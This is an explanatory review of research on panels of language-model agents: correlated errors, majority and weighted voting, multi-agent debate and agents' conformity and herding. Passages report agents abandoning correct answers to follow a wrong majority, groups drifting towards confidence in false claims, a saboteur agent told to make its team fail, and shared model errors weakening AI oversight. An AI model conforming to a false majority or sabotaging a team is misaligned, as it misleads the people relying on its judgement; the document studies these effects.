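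Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For agents that are right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84. If the latent correlation ρ is 0.58, √ρ is 0.76 and Φ(−0.84 / 0.76) is about 0.135, so an unlimited number of such agents would lower the error rate only from 20% to 13.5%. With a latent correlation of 0.2, the error rate would fall to about 3%.

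The higher value is realistic. Li and Hai measured latent correlations among 28 models and found values of about 0.6 between models from different families and near 1 between reruns of the same model. Real panels depart from the formula because it assumes that all agents are equally accurate and equally correlated.

The error-floor formula uses the latent correlation, whereas the formula for the effective number of votes uses the correlation between recorded right and wrong answers, which is usually lower. For two agents that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.58 produces a recorded correlation of about 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the error-floor formula would wrongly give a floor of about 8% instead of 13.5%.

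### Questions that every agent gets wrong

The all-wrong rate caps the accuracy of any rule that picks one agent's answer, including every vote, weighted or not, and every system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this cap for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The all-wrong rate was thus 5.2%, and no rule of this kind could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect choice among the 67 models' answers would have added 11.2 points.

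Average correlation cannot reveal the all-wrong rate. To see why, take two panels of three agents and a test of four questions:

| | Panel A: agents that are wrong | Panel B: agents that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Question 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Question 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| All-wrong rate | 0% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 25% right | 75% right |

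In both panels, each agent is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives both panels three effective votes. Yet at least one agent in panel A is right on every question, while all the agents in panel B are wrong on the first. The majority vote still does better in panel B, where it is wrong only on that question, than in panel A, where it is wrong on three. An operator therefore has to count the questions that every agent gets wrong and measure the majority vote's accuracy directly.

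Chen found that all the models in a real panel get the same question wrong more often than their pairwise correlations would suggest. A statistical model like Li and Hai's, fitted to the average latent correlation, predicted that all 67 AI models would fail the same 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems. The actual rate was about two and a half times as high, and the discrepancy grew with the number of AI models. Chen also reports that an earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the recorded correlation (0.53) instead of the latent one (0.78), which made the actual rate look 32 times as high as predicted.

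How often all models fail on the same question depends greatly on the form of the questions. When Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, there was no question that all of them got wrong. With the options removed, they all failed on the same 10 (12.7%). A panel of five models graded the free answers, so errors that the graders shared may have affected this figure. On difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 (7.9%). In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of hard questions that require searching the web, five models with built-in search all failed on the same 244 of 423 (57.7%).

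All-wrong rates based on few questions are imprecise. Chen's 17 failures in 330 are compatible with a true rate from 3.0% to 8.1%. The rate also falls as an operator adds agents, because even a weak agent is sometimes right by luck. Only rates for panels of similar size on similar questions are comparable.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or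 with the same architecture agreed more often, and accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so frequent agreement alone doesn't show that they make similar mistakes. The measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, then divides the remainder by the largest remainder possible. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

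Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this similarity comes from the models. Neither earlier baseline allows for some questions being harder than others, so two unrelated models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to share errors. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same leaderboards with difficulty added to the baseline, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

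Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows that this adjustment can also hide real similarity. The method could estimate a question's difficulty only from how many models got it wrong. When they included only OpenAI's models, the method treated those models' shared mistakes as evidence of hard questions and found almost no correlation. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that one can explain any pattern of shared errors as independent, given enough freedom in describing the questions.

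High correlations between forecasters' errors can come partly from the unpredictability of events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because all three would have the same error on each question.

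It is unclear whether better models share more blind spots or whether the questions they still miss are just the hardest, most ambiguous or wrongly marked ones. Goel and colleagues saw only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, which favours the first explanation, while the results of Jo and colleagues are consistent with either. The cause makes no difference to how accurate a vote is, but it does affect what to do next. Replacing one model with another may remove a blind spot that only some models share, but it won't help with a question that no model has the information to answer.

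### Where votes across models have helped

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or access to legal sources will improve reliability, but consensus will not.

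The fifteen models were about 75% accurate on average, and the vote still did better than eleven of them. A user who couldn't tell which models were strong would therefore have gained by counting votes. But shared errors made the vote much less accurate, since fifteen models with the same accuracies and unrelated errors would have produced a correct majority well over 95% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also stress that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The five questions that every model got wrong do not clearly show a shared misconception either. One depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the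 right answer.

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results for voting. Its panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, four models from different developers. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition, a vote with one answer from each model was right 70% of the time, while a vote among 32 runs of Qwen alone was right 43% of the time. Another experiment used the panel's answers to select among twelve solutions that Qwen wrote for each problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, this method chose a correct solution 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among Qwen's own answers.

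Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. This can explain why a mixed panel beat repeated runs of one model. It can't explain why Liu's vote succeeded and Kohli's did not, because the correlation among Kohli's judges was even lower, at 0.39 on MNLI.

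One difference is that Liu mostly compared the vote with repeated runs of a single model, while Kohli compared it with the best member of the panel. Liu acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. In a programming test, for example, Liu's vote scored 90.9% and the best member scored 93.3%. On the 2024 AIME, removing either Qwen or DeepSeek would have raised the vote's score from 70% to 77%.

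The studies also differed in how many answers a model could give. A wrong answer to a competition problem can be almost any number, so wrong models seldom agree. Kohli's judges had three labels to choose from on MNLI, and the models in the Colombian test had four options. In Liu's data, all four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME questions, 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in a general knowledge test with up to ten options. Liu examined the six unanimous errors in science and found that two were correct answers in a form the grading program did not recognise. In one of the other four, the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave it per gram.

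The gains varied even within mathematics. When members were equally accurate, panels of distinct models beat repeated runs of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, but by little or nothing on the 2025 competition and the science questions. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

### Choosing the panel

An operator who wants agents to vote should first look for agents of similar accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models, and on the harder questions a trio's majority vote scored on average 10 points below its best member. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

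Among agents of similar strength, a few that make different mistakes can replace a larger panel. In Kohli's MNLI data, groups of five judges averaged 1.96 effective votes, and the three least similar judges had 1.95. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the nine judges raised the vote's accuracy by 1.3 points. Low correlation isn't enough by itself, though, because the errors of an agent that answers at random are also unrelated to anyone else's.

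Knowing which companies made two models is a poor guide to whether they share errors. In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, that chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related.

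Another option is to give the agents different evidence or tools. One agent might search case law, another read the contract and a third run calculations, so a gap in one source need not mislead all three. This seems most promising when agents fail because they lack information. For example, several of the hardest Colombian questions required a document missing from the request or a ruling newer than the models' training. But agents with a search tool can still all be wrong, as they were on 244 questions in *HyperBrowseComp*. Asking for more reasoning may not make the agents differ either. When Kohli's judges reasoned step by step before answering, their correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the vote's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

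If one agent clearly beats the vote on questions that weren't used to choose it, the operator should use that agent alone. The test questions have to resemble the real ones, because the best agent can change with the task. In Kohli's panel, Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SNLI. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a different model for each question, and none reliably beat using the best model throughout. Using a single model is also cheaper, but the user no longer sees disagreements that might reveal a doubtful answer.

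## Letting the agents confer before they answer

So far, the agents have answered alone, but they can instead deliberate. In *multi-agent debate*, a widely studied form of deliberation, each agent answers independently, receives the other agents' answers, usually with their reasoning, and then answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote usually decides the group's answer.

Discussion could help by exposing errors. Suppose four agents calculate the cost of a loan and three overlook a fee. A vote returns the wrong figure. If the fourth agent's working mentions the fee, the others can correct their sums, provided they check the point and don't just side with the majority. Discussion can also combine facts held by different agents. If one agent has read that a part takes six weeks to arrive and another that the customer needs it in five, neither knows that the order will be late, and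 counting their separate answers won't reveal it.

Discussion could do harm if agents copy early answers. If the first agent guesses wrongly and an unsure second agent follows it, the third sees two agents in agreement and may mistake this for two independent opinions. By the end, five votes may rest on one guess. The second agent may also have had a good reason for its doubt, but the others never learn of it because the agent stops mentioning it after changing its answer.

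### Debate compared with a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much of the benefit of debate comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. Five copies of one small model answered questions from seven tests, and either voted on their first answers or debated for two, three or five rounds before voting. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the vote 76.9% and the various forms of debate between 65.5% and 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4% and the forms of debate between 56.7% and 69.9%.

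Much of Qwen's shortfall comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and no form of debate scored more than 84%. On the other six tests, Qwen averaged 73.4% with two rounds of debate in which every agent saw every answer, and 73.2% with the vote. Llama still scored 2.5 points higher with the vote on those six. Debate seldom did better than the vote, even though two rounds require three answers from each agent instead of one.

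Choi and colleagues explain this result with a mathematical model of how agents revise their beliefs. In effect, each agent has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer, and answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, then draws again.

If a of the s balls stand for the right answer, the agent is right with probability p = a/s. Suppose that it then sees n answers, of which c are right. Its new probability of being right is:

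(a + c) / (s + n)

If the agents it hears from are also right with probability p on average, then c averages np, so the expected new probability is (ps + np) / (s + n), which equals p.

An agent with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one is right 60% of the time. Suppose it sees five answers from agents like itself and adds a ball for each. On average three of the answers are right, which gives nine right balls out of fifteen, still 60%. If all five are right, its chance of being right rises to 73%, and if none is, it falls to 40%. Debate can make a particular panel more or less accurate, but it doesn't change the average accuracy. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

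By Condorcet's formula, a vote among five of these agents is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion. Under the same model, one round of discussion lowers this to 67.5%, because all five agents have added the same balls and so share the same good or bad luck.

Estornell and Liu showed in 2024 that debates often converge on the majority's opinion, even when that opinion is a common misconception. A vote without discussion would produce the same error, but it would at least record which agents disagreed.

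### When the argument fails

The proof assumes that agents count answers, give each the same weight, and ignore the reasons for them. It also assumes that the agents each one hears from are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Debate could help if right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones, as they should be when agents can check a calculation or a quotation.

To see how much this might add, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote. Real questions come without an answer key, so the researchers also tried two methods that don't need one. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. In the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both methods averaged between 74% and 76%, better than ordinary debate but still below the plain vote.

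Debate had mixed results when the agents were given different roles. On medical questions, a panel with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored up to 84.2% after debate, compared with 82.4% with a vote. On grade-school mathematics, a panel with roles scored at most 89% after debate, compared with 93.7% with a vote.

### Ending with a vote, a consensus or a judge

A discussion can end when enough agents agree or when they vote. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree. Each panel had three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model in different expert roles.

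Consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 percentage points on three tests of knowledge, but voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three tests of reasoning. The gain from voting varied greatly. On murder mysteries, voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, while on multi-step common-sense reasoning questions they scored 58.6% and 58.4%. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, whereas consensus makes them check a factual claim repeatedly. Consensus was also better at recognising questions that the accompanying text did not answer.

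Voting panels also had to discuss for three rounds before their first vote, while consensus panels finished after 1.4 rounds on average. The extra discussion probably does not explain the advantage of voting, since accuracy tended to fall slightly as rounds increased in a separate experiment with one to ten rounds. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy. Approval voting, in which agents may vote for as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because agents often approved every answer.

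An operator can also skip the discussion and have a judge choose among independent answers. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) had five small models each answer 270 questions and GPT-4o pick the best answer to each. They report a win rate of 82.5% for this method, against 13.8% for a structured debate that used about two and a half times as much text.

The way Kaushal and Singh decided the winners weakens this result. GPT-4o both picked the best draft and compared the final answers, so the method that used its pick had an advantage if GPT-4o preferred the same kind of answer both times. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of the comparisons. The headline figures are win rates rather than accuracy, although the questions had reference answers. The four methods' win rates add up to about 100%, so debate's 13.8% appears to be its share of all wins rather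 than how often it won head to head. The other two methods had GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, rank or score the drafts without any debate. Their win rates of 3.2% and 0.6% may reflect the weaker model more than the lack of deliberation.

### When one agent knows more than the others

Choi's main experiments used copies of one model, so no agent was an expert. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four models with different abilities. Each model gave its own answer, then the team discussed the question for four rounds and voted. The researchers used 100 questions from each of five tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard academic questions (HLE) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

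| Test | Vote without discussion | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| HLE | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

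Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. They choose the best member separately for each question, picking an agent that answered correctly if there was one. On HLE, at least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions and the team was right on 28%, so the shortfall is 19.5 / 47.5, or 41.1%. This is a demanding standard, since some of the members' right answers may have been lucky guesses.

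According to the paper's summary, these losses occurred even when the team knew who the expert was, but the figures in its results are for teams that did not know. For teams that did, the same calculation gives losses of 3.7% to 24.2%. These teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. However, the researchers used the correct answers to name an expert for each question, which is help that no real team would have. On SimpleQA, the instructions even stated that the expert's first answer was known to be correct, and the team still sometimes chose another.

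Without this help, the teams scored below the best single model on all five tests. The gap was 10.5 points on MATH-500 and only 0.5 to 2 points on the other four, which could be chance with so few questions. The teams still beat the plain vote on all five. On HLE, GPT-5 alone was right 29% of the time and the other three members between 12.5% and 15%. A plain vote scored 14%, and discussion raised this to 28%. The weaker models evidently adopted many of the strongest one's answers, which they cannot do in a vote without discussion. When agents differ in ability, discussion can therefore be much better than a plain vote and still no better than asking the best agent.

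### How compromise dilutes expertise

Pappu and colleagues studied dilution by giving expert information to only one of four agents. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the moon. The error was the number of places between each item's position and its position in NASA's ranking, added up over all the items. The informed agent had an error of about 15 on its own, but its team had an error of about 25, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. When all four agents had the expert information, the team's error was 16, so discussion itself added little error.

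A similar task about survival at sea gave similar results. Naming the expert helped somewhat in a third task, where teams ranked candidates for student president. Their error fell from 99% above the expert's to 74% above.

The transcripts suggest why teams did badly. When the expert and another agent disagreed about where to rank an item, agents often proposed a position in between. Teams that compromised more tended to fall further behind the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the student election. Teams did better when the other members deferred to the expert and worse when the expert gave way. The task at sea showed the same pattern, but it could have been due to chance. A model labelled the transcripts, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. These correlations can't prove that compromise caused the losses, but it seems the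 most likely cause because the gap closes once every agent has the same information.

When Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, the larger teams did worse relative to the expert on all three tasks. Averaging would have this effect, since an expert makes up half of a team of two but only an eighth of a team of eight.

Human teams seem to handle experts better. In earlier experiments, they matched the expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. Pappu and colleagues relied on those experiments rather than testing people. Their ranking tasks used two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may defer to experts more readily.

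Compromise also seems to protect a team against sabotage. In another experiment, one member received the worst possible ranking and was told to make the team fail. The team's results hardly got worse, probably because the others diluted the saboteur's ranking just as they would have diluted an expert's. However, each condition had only three runs. No other member had expert information, so it is unclear whether a team would side with an expert against a saboteur.

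### Following the majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted this experiment by asking a model the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus. Comparing the two distributions of answers, they found that frontier models conform. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes other research in which models that did well alone on a simple visual test gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority.

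*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports, by contrast, that models almost always ignored a unanimous wrong majority when the request did not name the Asch experiment. Naming it had no effect on two Llama models but made gpt-oss-120B start to conform. When the request also gave gpt-oss-120B an agreeable personality, it followed the majority on 96.7% of the trials. Some of the conformity in other studies may therefore come from models that recognise a famous experiment and reproduce its result.

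Ordinary conversation can produce conformity without any such cue. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private opinion took part in a group discussion. Removing a statement that the others seemed supportive lowered conformity by only 3.2 percentage points on average, while removing the goal of fitting in lowered it by 14 points. The agents also underestimated private opposition to a view by 14 to 38 points when 80% of the group opposed it.

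De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They gave groups two opinions to choose between. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and then stated its own choice. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the probability of choosing the first opinion well:

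P = ½ · (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the first opinion's share of the group minus the second's, and h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The *majority force* β measures how strongly the majority pulls on an agent. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2, and the model has no leaning of its own. If β is 1, an agent joins the majority 60% of the time and the split tends to stay as it is, much as in Choi's urn. If β is 2, it joins 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow until nearly everyone agrees.

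The final consensus can then depend on which position has more support at the start. Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always settled on gender self-identification when they began evenly split between it and an opposing position. When 90% of the agents began with the opposing position, nearly every run ended with that position instead. De Marzo and colleagues also temporarily added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and the group kept the position these agents had pushed it to after they were removed. On other questions, the model's own leaning outweighed the starting split, and groups returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels from any starting point.

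In an earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents chose between two options with nothing to favour either. Groups could reach consensus up to a size that depended on the model. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that in the version later published in *Science Advances* the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while 1,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, because agents can recognise a large majority in a list of any length but miss a narrow one in a long list. There was no right answer, so even agreement among 1,000 agents gave no information about any fact.

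### What happens when agents see the vote count

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents see how many others have already supported each option. Agents chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, they also saw how many recommendations each song already had. The experiment covered 13 models, with 17 separate groups of at least several hundred agents for each model.

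Showing agents the counts changed the results for every model. Their recommendations moved away from those of independent agents, which had judged the songs without counts, and separate groups of the same model made different songs popular. For all 13 models, when the songs appeared in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did.

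Models with stronger reasoning tended to herd less, but they did not reliably recover from an early mistake. In the original experiment with people, popularity moved closer to independent taste over time in 15 of 16 groups. Among AI agents, it moved closer in some groups and further away in others. The departure from independent choices was about nine times as large for AI agents as for people when songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when they appeared by popularity. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the people had listened to real songs and downloaded them. No song was objectively best, so the experiment measured departures from independent judgement, not errors.

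### Who sees whose answers

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that limiting which agents can communicate has little effect on a group's final beliefs. An operator might consider such limits if full discussion makes agents copy one another. In the study, groups of 12 agents stated how likely a claim was to be true, saw another agent's estimate and revised their own. Changing the network, for example from a ring to a star, moved a group's final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

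Each model had its own tendency to drift up or down during these exchanges. If every round raises the average belief by two points, a group that starts at 30% will reach 70% after twenty rounds. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the models' measured responses, four of the eight models ended up confident in false claims. Wording also affected the average final belief, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 76% with neutral messages and 48% with assertive ones. All eight models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, but an operator can test any panel the same way by checking whether belief in known falsehoods grows during discussion.

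The network can still determine whether a group agrees at all. Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, arranged 50 agents in a ring and asked each to estimate the time of an event. They showed each agent only its neighbours' estimates and told it to average them with its own. In all 20 runs with GPT-5 mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbours gave similar times, but the panel's estimates covered the entire clock. When each agent saw as many peers as before, but from all over the panel, everyone agreed in all 25 runs.

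The starting estimates favoured this outcome because they were already in order around the clock. A second experiment used scores for short passages of text, which is closer to what a panel of judges does. Rewiring again made agreement more uniform across the panel, but Hirota and colleagues did not measure whether the scores became more accurate. An operator who lets judges see a few neighbours' scores should therefore check agreement across the whole panel and not assume that more agreement means better judging.

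### Consensus at an extreme

Pappu's teams tended to settle in the middle, but discussion can also lead a group to an extreme. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must harm one of two groups. The models voted privately, then debated for up to five rounds if they disagreed. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before debating and on 94.7% afterwards.

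The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people who had faced similar dilemmas. For each feature, such as age or species, they calculated how much it changed the chance that a group would be spared. The average distance between the models' results and people's rose from 0.209 for the initial votes to 0.315 for the final decisions. People usually, but not always, save humans over animals. The models started close to this pattern and moved towards always saving humans, which raised the distance for species from 0.030 to 0.368. Discussion brought the models closer to people on gender and age.

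The comparison exaggerates the effect of discussion. The initial figure pools the separate votes, so it preserves splits such as three to two, whereas the final decision is usually unanimous. A simple majority vote would also have removed the splits. The individual models' distances from human choices rose by only 0.036 on average, mostly because of one model, Qwen3-235B. The group's distance rose more, mainly because the models lost differences that had partly cancelled out. Human preferences are also not a ground truth for moral questions. Even so, the experiment shows that near-unanimity after a debate need not represent a moderate position or the panel's initial range of opinion.

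### How to run a discussion

Operators should record each agent's answer before the discussion starts. On questions with known answers, they can then compare the first vote with the last and count how many agents changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Writing independent answers first may also improve the result. Kaesberg and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 3.3% by having every agent draft a solution before any contact. When no correct answer is available, the records still show whether a unanimous panel was divided at the start. The same precaution applies to AI peer reviewers that can read one another's reviews.

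Agents should not see vote counts or a list of answers in order of popularity, because such cues strongly affected the song recommendations. Hiding these cues will not remove all conformity, since agents can still infer the majority view from the conversation. Stopping after one or two rounds limits the time they have to converge.

It also seems better for agents to exchange evidence than verdicts. An agent that has found a clause in a contract can quote it without adding that the contract is void, so the others can draw their own conclusions. One of Kaesberg and colleagues' prompts similarly lets agents share their reasoning but not their final solutions. Telling agents who has which information can also help. When Pappu and colleagues divided the facts about the student candidates among four agents, teams made 66% more errors than one agent with all the facts. Telling them who knew what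 reduced this gap to 17%, although it made almost no difference on the moon task.

Even strong instructions to defer may not make a team as good as its expert. Pappu and colleagues searched automatically for better instructions on the moon task, and the search ended with one that told agents to copy the expert exactly. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert's own error was 13.6. An operator can let a known expert answer alone, have the other agents check the answer for specific mistakes, and then decide whether their objections justify a change.

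## Weighting votes and finding a correct minority

An operator can let the best agent decide alone or give every agent an equal vote. A weighted vote is a middle course, in which a more accurate agent counts for more but enough of the others can still overrule it. In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best weights for a yes-or-no question when the voters' errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, describe the weight as the log-odds that a voter is right. For an agent with competence p, it is:

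w = log(p / (1 − p))

To see where this comes from, suppose that agent A, with a competence of 0.9, answers yes, while B and C, with a competence of 0.7 each, answer no. If the truth is yes, A is right and the other two are wrong, so the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If the truth is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. If yes and no were equally likely before the vote, yes is now 62% likely.

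Each agent's vote multiplies the odds of its answer by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a vote in which each agent has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A's weight of 2.20 exceeds the combined 1.69 of B and C. If a fourth agent with a competence of 0.7 sides with B and C, their total rises to 2.54 and the best answer becomes no.

An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so a yes vote from it counts as evidence for no.

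In this example, weighting the votes mostly keeps the three weaker agents from making the group less accurate than A alone. A is right 90% of the time. An equal vote among the four agents, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right 84.7% of the time. The weighted vote is right 91.0% of the time, so the weaker agents add one percentage point to A's accuracy.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with m possible answers, the best weight is log((m − 1) · p / (1 − p)), assuming an agent's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. On a four-option question, A's weight becomes 3.30 and B and C have a combined weight of 3.89, so they now outvote A if they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence here because two independent agents seldom pick the same wrong option out of three. If they share a misconception, the formula gives them far too much weight.

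Weighting votes also depends on measuring competence accurately. In the yes-or-no example, A should outweigh B and C together only if its competence is above about 0.845. A test of 100 questions measures a competence of 0.9 to within about six percentage points, so the low end of the range is about 0.84, close to the threshold.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

Operators often have no correct answers to measure agents' competence against. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate competence from the votes alone. In outline, the method treats the majority's answers as a provisional answer key and scores each agent against it. It then weights the votes by those scores to produce a better key, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

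A small case shows why this can work. Two independent agents agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. A and B, with competences of 0.9 and 0.7, therefore agree 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A and C also agree 66% of the time, while B and C agree 58% of the time. For any independent pair with competences p and q:

(2p − 1) · (2q − 1) = 2 × agreement rate − 1

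The three agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown competences. If the agents do better than chance, the only solution is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, so the competences can be calculated without an answer key.

Now suppose C is a copy of B, so it always gives the same answer. The agreement rates become 66%, 66% and 100%. The same equations now give a competence of 100% for B and C and 66% for A. The method scores agents by their agreement, so the two that make the same mistakes get the highest scores, and the best agent gets a lower score for disagreeing with them. *AGORA* (2026) proposes another way to combine judges' scores without labels, and similarly warns that the result inherits any bias all the judges share.

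*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method on nine small models, each with at most 3 billion parameters. The 1,560 questions were mostly multiple choice. Each model either cast one vote or answered eight times and split its vote in proportion to its answers.

| Source of the weights | One vote per model | Vote split over eight answers |
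|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Estimated from votes alone | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Measured with correct answers | 73.0% | 76.2% |

The best single model scored 75.0%, 12 points more than an equal vote. Weights calculated from the votes alone closed most of that gap and did about as well as weights that used the answer key. Nearly all the gain over the best model came from grade-school mathematics, where that model was weak and another was strong.

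These models shared errors, but they also differed greatly in skill, so even rough weights were probably much better than equal ones. The false assumption of independence harmed the method's probability estimates more than its choice of answers. It gave its chosen answers an average 99.1% chance of being right, but only 76.9% of them were.

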